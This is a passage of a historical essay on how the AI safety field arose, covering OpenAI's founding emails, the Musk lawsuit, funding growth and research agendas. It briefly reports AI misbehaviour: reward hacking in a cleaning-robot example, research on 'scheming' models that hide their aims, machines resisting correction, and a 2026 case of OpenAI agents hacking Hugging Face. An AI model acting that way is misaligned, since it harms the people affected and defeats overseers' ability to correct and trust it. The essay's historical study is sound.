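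The posts show a clear link between Altman and the earlier calls. He thanked Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and especially Dario Amodei for reading drafts. He also doubted that safeguards would hold, because "humans will always be the weak link", and referred readers to "AI-in-a-box" experiments like Yudkowsky's.

Altman asked for regulation as well as research. He wrote that good regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He wanted governments to watch for groups building such machines, and suggested that beyond a certain point developers should work only on computers with no network connection. A person would have to approve every new version of a program that improved itself. He admitted that nobody knew how to do most of this, and said intensive technical research should begin at once.

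On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". In that case, he continued, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails that came out through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. With its assumptions filled in, the argument runs:

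1. Somebody will eventually build superhuman AI, and nobody can prevent it.
2. Whoever builds it first may gain enormous power over everyone else.
3. The group most likely to be first should not have that power.
4. So people who care about safety should try to build it before that group does.

Good and Bostrom had supplied much of the first two steps, and Altman and Musk added the third, their distrust of Google. The conclusion follows only if the new competitor does not make everyone hurry. If it does, the safer group may win and still have too little time to make its machine safe. Anyone who distrusts the leading company can also easily reuse the argument by putting that company's name in the third step.

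In June Altman told Musk that the mission would be to create the first general AI, and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". They had also been planning a public letter about regulation. Altman, who had publicly called for regulation months earlier, thought they should wait until the laboratory was under way before releasing the letter. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, had just left the payments company Stripe and already wanted to work on AI. In *My path to OpenAI*, he recalls asking Altman what the laboratory was for and hearing, "To build safe human-level AI". The guests at a dinner that summer included Musk, the Google researcher Ilya Sutskever, Amodei, and Paul Christiano, who had attended the Singularity Institute's first research workshop. They decided that the organisation had to be a nonprofit, so that no other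 incentive could dilute its mission, and that it had to do research as advanced as anyone's, but these requirements soon proved hard to combine.

### What "open" meant

OpenAI's founders made real but limited plans for safety. In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. A draft announcement for what was then YC AI promised to share its work freely "with an exception for safety", and listed among the donors Thiel, who had already backed the Singularity Institute and DeepMind. The opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December did not mention safety, but by the launch three days later someone had added the word "safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quotes the launch statement, which said OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

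Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) answered within a week with a story about a cheap nuclear bomb. To stop any one country from monopolising the bomb, well-meaning people send instructions to every household. A small mistake in assembly blows up half the world, so the world soon ends. The story is an argument against OpenAI's plan if the main danger is an accident. Wide distribution makes more sense if the main danger is one company or government with too much power, and Brockman defended it on that basis, saying that many AI systems of similar ability could restrain any one bad actor.

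In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court record sent Musk the essay and warned that openness might increase the danger. Sutskever agreed with much of it. He wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was still right in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." The founders thus accepted a safety argument against openness, their most famous principle, within a month of announcing it, but kept to it for the time being, partly because it attracted staff.

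OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for researchers. On launch day Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers", and OpenAI soon raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. In February Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". This is quite close to the panic Legg had predicted in 2011, but it came from people trying to make AI safe, and Legg's own company, DeepMind, had set it off.

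By July 2017 Sutskever had a plan for "the business of building safe AGI". It required the best results in the field every year, an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, more staff, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". None of these four items was safety research, but in the message describing the plan he also reported progress against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool an AI system. He promised to solve that problem completely by the end of August, but researchers are still working on it.

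The plan needed far more money than donors were giving, and within days Brockman proposed turning the nonprofit into a for-profit company from 2018. The founders now also feared that one of their own could gain too much power. In talks about the new structure that August, Brockman and Sutskever insisted that no single person, including Musk, should end up with absolute control of AGI. According to an exhibit listed by Tech Emails, Sutskever also told Musk that he shared the fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

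### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity to which he had given $38 million into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). On 18 May the jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only questions about the deadline for suing, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026).

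The dated emails are more useful for history than the verdict, because people now have billions of dollars at stake in how 2015 is remembered. Musk said in testimony quoted by The Decoder that he came up with the idea for OpenAI and deliberately chose a charity over a business. He also repeated his story that OpenAI would not exist if Google's co-founder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Mallaby identifies a different turning point, the success of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which "the incentives for gradualism crumbled".

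| Later account | What the emails show |
|---|---|
| Musk came up with the idea | On 25 May 2015 Altman proposed the project, and Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation" |
| Musk chose a charity over a business | On 20 November 2015 he thought an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" was probably better |
| Page's insult led to OpenAI | Altman's first message already named Google as the company to beat |
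| ChatGPT ended gradualism | OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for staff from the day OpenAI launched |

The emails are not conclusive, because Musk and Altman may have discussed the idea before May and both sides had reasons to publish the messages that helped them. Mallaby's claim could still be true if it is about how quickly companies released products rather than about competition for researchers, which began much earlier.

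### Would it have happened anyway?

A defender of the founders would say that powerful AI was coming regardless, and that it was better if some of the people building it feared it. DeepMind and OpenAI both hired safety researchers, who could study the most advanced systems from the inside. A critic would answer that the warnings gave ambitious people a reason to build powerful AI, access to donors, and a mission that attracted talent. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* argues that fear of AGI in a single organisation's hands drove the founders to seek the capital that created today's arms race. According to ABC News, the witness, Stuart Russell, testified that this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

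The two sides could agree about how much the companies sped up AI and still disagree about whether they did harm. For example, if each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and having safety-minded people in charge lowers it by three, the companies did more good than harm as long as they brought dangerous AI forward by less than three years. Nobody knows either number, but there is some evidence about them.

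Large companies were already investing heavily in deep learning, and would have done so without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Brockman noted in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. That spring Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears "hysterical", so a company whose leader rejected the warnings was bidding for the same people. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 graphics processors, over 160 times as many as OpenAI had.

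Amodei, whom the safety movement counted as one of its own, was a key figure in OpenAI's work on the large language models that led to ChatGPT, according to Semafor. Other companies might have released such a chatbot more slowly. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Anthropic had a chatbot but was holding it back over safety concerns. If that account is right, OpenAI hurried because of a rumour about another company founded to make AI safe, and the rest of the industry then hurried too. Five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

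Google's internal plans from 2021 and 2022 would be the best evidence on this point, because they would show when it meant to release its own chatbot without being forced to. For DeepMind, it would help to know whether anyone else would have funded the company in 2010. To measure the benefit, someone would need a list of decisions that safety staff changed even though the change significantly hurt their employer. The size of safety teams is a poor substitute, since a company can employ many safety staff and still overrule them.

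On present evidence, the warnings were a cause of OpenAI's founding, because its founders wrote down their reasons at the time. The warnings probably also made it easier to start DeepMind. The evidence that they greatly accelerated the underlying technology is weaker and comes mostly from the events around ChatGPT. In 2023, Tallinn said that "Plan A failed," referring to the safety-minded strategy he had tried to make work with his own money.

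Anthropic began with the same argument, this time about OpenAI. People familiar with its founding told Semafor that Amodei and his colleagues left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in the new company but worried that it was also "proliferation". He later told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but that he was not sure anyone should be building such systems. By then he wanted governments to cap the computing power companies could use to train new models.

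## Money, people and ideas after 2015

In 2014 two small institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did nearly all the work that anyone called AI safety, and spent $1.75 million between them. In 2026 donors expected to give about a thousand times as much. The growth began around the time of the 2015 letter and soon after deep learning started to work well, so the dates alone can't show how much the earlier calls contributed to it.

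### Counting money and people

The figure for 2014 comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar. He added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce the existential risk from superintelligence. Their spending roughly doubled to $3.28 million in 2015 and doubled again to $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. He left out people working on near-term policy, and computer scientists who studied verification or control for other reasons. For companies, he estimated how much time researchers spent on safety and assumed a full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year.

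The grants that Musk funded account for much of the growth in 2016 but none of it in 2015. Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent nothing in the first year and 37 per cent of their money in the second. The grants totalled about $7 million, so the recipients would have spent $2.6 million in 2016, or four-fifths of that year's increase. The true share was probably lower, because some of the teams studied subjects that may fall outside his definition. He attributed the 2015 increase mostly to MIRI's growth and the first safety work at companies.

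Nobody seems to have counted the field's staff in 2014. Farquhar estimated that at the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that 400 people worked in the field in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. For 2025, he estimated 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work.

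McAleese found the organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many staff they had. Readers quickly corrected him in the comments. A reader from a Berkeley centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that he had missed many Chinese groups. Another, from a Cambridge centre he had credited with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant subjects. His total covers only the staff of organisations known for AI safety, so it misses researchers who do similar work elsewhere.

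His graph of earlier years is much less reliable than his totals for 2022 and 2025. His table has only one headcount for each organisation, and he seems to have used it for every year since the organisation's founding. That would give DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2014, but Farquhar could find only three or four there at the end of 2016.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best list of recent funding and covers 13 funders. Its rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of this money appears twice because funders give to one another, and the list omits what companies spend on their own safety staff. For the years in between, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset posted on LessWrong, lists individual grants from governments and private donors.

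| Year | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | No count |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | 11 to 14 technical researchers at four groups, at the end of 2016 |
| 2022 | $242 million for 2022 and 2023 together | 400 |
| 2025 | $566 million | 1,100 |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion (expected) | No count |

These figures measure different things, so the thousandfold increase is only a rough estimate. Even if half of the 2026 total is double counted or never arrives, funding has grown several hundredfold.

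Research has probably grown less than funding. Farquhar pointed out that when someone left a nonprofit for OpenAI, their recorded cost could rise tenfold while they did much the same work. Some of the new money pays for computing and for salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the dataset misses too much private giving to show whether it did. It lists only $335 million from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, less than the largest private donor says it committed in 2025 alone.

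### Open Philanthropy and the Puerto Rico conference

That donor is Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had in 2012 advised donors against supporting the Singularity Institute, but he already thought the subject important. When his staff began investigating global catastrophes, they knew the arguments about AI and wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had paid so little attention to them.

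GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) explains that the staff paused their inquiry into these risks when they learned of the Puerto Rico conference. They attended the conference, then reviewed the open letter and its research priorities. They were not sure whether the signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control. If the signatories did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without giving it much thought, the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so, which was also a reason for concern.

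This reasoning could have turned out wrong, although it looks rigged because both possibilities lead to the same conclusion. Leading researchers might have studied the arguments and had a good rebuttal. GiveWell's staff looked for one, wrote to senior computer scientists, and found most of the objections unconvincing. They thought many critics were still responding to stories about conscious, angry machines.

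Open Philanthropy's entry into the field is therefore one of the better-documented effects of the 2015 conference and letter, which supplied evidence on the question its staff had been asking. It might still have entered without them, since Karnofsky had discussed AI at length with Jaan Tallinn and Dario Amodei in 2011 and, according to the report, informal discussions had gone on for several years.

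Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki. In March 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million for general support, nearly three times what Farquhar had forecast a few weeks earlier for the entire field that year. OpenAI could spend the money on any of its research, so it is debatable how much of the grant counts as safety funding. In 2019 Open Philanthropy put $55 million into founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

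More recent grants are far larger. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

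The head of this programme gives several reasons for the increase, including rapid progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and the prospect of many new donors. None of these reasons is an argument by Good, Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But the same post thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in 2012 and now helps to choose grants, for working on the problem "well before the rest of the world caught up". Progress in AI seems to explain why so much money was available in 2026, and the earlier calls help to explain why experienced people were ready to spend it.

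Other people from the earlier history still influence where the money goes. Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are two of the fifteen evaluators who advise Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expected to grant about $45 million in its first round.

The second-largest funder on Manifund's list is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The technology site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth, because so much of the expected new money belongs to their founders, staff and foundations. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally donates its shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports, but other donors to the field still hold shares in AI companies.

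### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and four others published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described five ways a learning system could cause accidents. Their main example was a robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do | An older version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | Weld and Etzioni's construction robot, which leaves a steamroller on the highway |
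| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | The vacuum cleaner of the 2015 research priorities, which dumps dirt to collect it again |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone, because it can't ask about every object | Wiener's operators, who can't keep up with their machine |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Wiener's war machine, which can't practise on real nuclear wars |
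| Robustness to distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor | Dietterich's "unknown unknowns" |

All five problems have precedents, though these did not necessarily influence the later work. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller connect three of them to the philosophers: side effects to Bostrom's example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the problem of supervising a superintelligence. The other two owe more to ordinary engineering and statistics. Roboticists needed robots that could learn without wrecking themselves, and statisticians had long known that a model can fail on data unlike the data it was built from.

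The authors' earlier contacts and advisory work are stronger evidence of influence. Amodei had talked with Karnofsky and Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, and Paul Christiano, a co-author, had attended the institute's first research workshop. Amodei and another co-author, Jacob Steinhardt, were also scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. The 2015 GiveWell report lists research they recommended, including ways for machines to learn values instead of having programmers specify them, and better calibration, meaning that a system's confidence matches how often it is right. A year before the paper, two of its authors were already turning old worries about superintelligence into machine learning problems and advising a donor who could fund the work.

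The paper's main contribution was to turn these problems into ones that researchers could study with existing systems. A graduate student could train a simulated robot, count the vases it broke, and try to reduce the number without having an opinion on superintelligence. Good had never given his readers such a definite task, and Weld and Etzioni's version had relied on a kind of planner that most of the field was abandoning.

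The effect was not immediate. In February 2017 Farquhar still considered MIRI's mathematical agenda the largest coherent research project, and wanted more people to take up the "Concrete Problems" agenda. Later that year Christiano and colleagues published a method for training a system on people's choices between pairs of its actions. It partly addresses the problem of scalable oversight, since people judge only a small sample of the system's behaviour. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 25 papers on this kind of training in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Most of that growth probably came from people who wanted better chatbots, so it reflects the method's usefulness more than concern about safety.

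Some of today's most popular safety research has little connection to the five problems. The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The closest earlier request came from the AAAI panel, which asked for programs that could explain their reasoning.

### A centre at Berkeley

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, with a grant from Open Philanthropy that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts at $5.6 million. By Farquhar's count, that is nearly as much as the whole field spent that year. CHAI's central idea, which Russell had been developing since 2014, was that a machine should start out unsure of what people want and learn it from them.

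The 2015 letter led fairly directly to the centre. Russell helped to write the letter's research priorities, one of the first grants went to Berkeley for work on learning people's preferences, and the centre's main funder had sent staff to Puerto Rico. Russell might well have founded something similar without the letter, since he already had his method and reputation, but raising several million dollars for it would have been harder.

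CHAI gave graduate students a respectable place to study the subject, but universities did not become the field's main home. In McAleese's table, university groups account for roughly 130 of the 604 people doing technical research in 2025. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Transformer is a news site, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

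Cost was another obstacle. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors, far beyond any university's budget, and the average doctoral student in computer science earned about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Good, Weld, Etzioni and Bostrom had all addressed academics, but by the time the subject grew, companies owned the most interesting machines. Student interest has since grown, and applications to MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

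### Deep learning and visible failures

Strong arguments do not seem to have been enough to create the field. Good's argument was available from 1965 and Yudkowsky's from the early 2000s, but only 13 of the roughly 70 technical organisations in McAleese's table date from before 2020. This timing fits the spread of large language models much better than the publication of any letter or book.

But deep learning alone does not explain why so many of these organisations study loss of control. Research on AI ethics, which concentrates on harms such as discrimination and surveillance, grew during the same years with little help from the earlier calls. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,959 papers on ethics, 2,874 on safety and 609 that mixed the two. Capable, widely used AI was evidently enough to produce a large literature on its harms,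 even without earlier warnings such as Bostrom's.

Failures of deployed systems helped ethics research more than safety research. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, while every program misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The result was easy to understand, and the companies could not call it speculative.

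Researchers who feared a loss of control had fewer such cases. GiveWell's 2015 report mentions the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within an hour, as an example of what can happen when people hand decisions to automatic systems they don't understand. That was a real failure of control, but no machine resisted correction. A closer case came in 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Coefficient Giving mentions the hack in its announcement of more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate it. Such events may now persuade more people than arguments do, but they came too late to explain how the field began.

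Most of the proportional growth in AI governance funding came before ChatGPT's release, from donors who already believed the warnings, when few politicians were interested. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes an explosion of this funding after the release, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But in the dataset, funding had already reached $10.3 million in 2022, and ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year.

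Deep learning would probably still have led to research on bias and reliability without the earlier calls, and perhaps eventually to research on loss of control. MIRI and FHI, however, would probably have remained small institutes with a few loyal donors if deep learning had not come along. The calls seem to have mattered most between about 2012 and 2022, when they brought the field founders, money and a list of problems before most people saw a need for them.

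### A community with its own forums

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described the AI safety community that grew out of this history as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of deciding what is true. Several of the researchers were from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. They examined the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that outsiders need to understand this culture to judge its claims. Members now work in companies, universities and government, so their claims reach policymakers who may know nothing about the forums.

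Much of the evidence supports this description. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a person must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual journals and conferences. According to Transformer, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

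The community's defenders say that formal publication is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Readers can also point out mistakes quickly in open comments. For example, McAleese's count of the field is a forum post, and people who worked at the places he had counted corrected it.

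Those corrections came from insiders, however, who are less likely to question assumptions that everyone on the forum shares. Some researchers compare recent studies of "scheming" AI, which hides its real aims, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into the animals' signs. These researchers consider the risk of scheming serious and want stricter experiments. Specialists in language processing similarly complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Dependence on a few donors makes both problems worse, because a researcher who doubts a popular idea may be contradicting the person who funds the work.

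### The argument about eugenics

In 2024, Gebru and Torres made a harsher argument, tracing the goal of building AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and that the prejudices of eugenics are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, companies use the language of safety to escape responsibility for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of a machine that is supposed to do everything.

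Some of the history is accurate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, and transhumanists openly want to improve human abilities through technology. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. I. J. Good considered breeding human geniuses in case machine intelligence reached a limit. Transformer reports that LessWrong still carries posts on "techno-eugenics" alongside alignment research.

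But AI safety has other origins. Wiener, Weld, Etzioni and the AAAI panel came to their concerns in other ways, and Russell had a method from his own field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* starts from Wiener, and takes him to mean that capable machines may come to question human control and try to reverse it. That was his weaker argument, about the clever slave. His bottle factory example doesn't depend on a machine wanting control, and a person can worry about it without wanting to improve the human race.

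The acronym also groups people who disagree about the main question. Max More wanted to embrace new technology, Ray Kurzweil expects to merge with it, and Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. It identifies a social network whose members read one another and share donors, but it is a poor predictor of what any of them thinks people should do.

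A more basic objection is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to find racial bias in software. Similarly, the claim that a machine with a badly chosen goal may resist correction is true or false regardless of what its first proponents believed about human breeding. Researchers have begun to test it on real systems.

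The field's origins matter more for its priorities, because no experiment can determine how much weight to give a possible catastrophe in 2050 relative to an unfair arrest today. If everyone who sets the priorities comes from the same small group, they may overlook harms to other people. Shared origins also make agreement within the field weaker evidence that the field is right.

Gebru and Torres's practical advice is now close to MIRI's, since both want companies to stop trying to build a machine that can do everything, but their reasons differ. MIRI thinks the attempt will succeed and kill everyone, while Gebru and Torres object to the harm it is already doing to people and reject the idea that such a machine could ever be properly tested.

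### Safety and ethics research

Critics also argue that work on distant catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now. The roughly equal numbers of conference papers on safety and ethics suggest that safety has not crowded ethics out of academic publishing. But these counts don't measure funding or how ministers and journalists spend their time, and nobody seems to have produced a funding total for ethics research to compare with the $1.85 billion. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but argues that superintelligence and AGI get too much attention when existing models already need regulation.

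Safety researchers have their own complaint, that a demand for AI to be just or inclusive may be right but does not specify what an engineer should change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Good's 1959 advice had the same weakness.

Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same group, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the data, the share of collaborations within the same group rose to 90.7 per cent, so contact between the groups depends on a fairly small number of people.

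Their labels exaggerate the separation somewhat. They sorted papers by key terms and counted people as safety authors only if all their papers matched safety terms alone. A safety author and an ethics author can therefore never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have put at least one of them in the mixed category. Among authors with two or more papers, 51 per cent were mixed, which suggests much less separation between the groups. However, a single paper is enough to make someone mixed, so that figure probably overstates the contact.

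The size of AI safety also depends on whether this is one field or two. The wide definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend includes research on biased software, which more than doubles the number of safety papers at those twelve conferences. It would also make Gebru, one of the field's best-known critics, a safety researcher.
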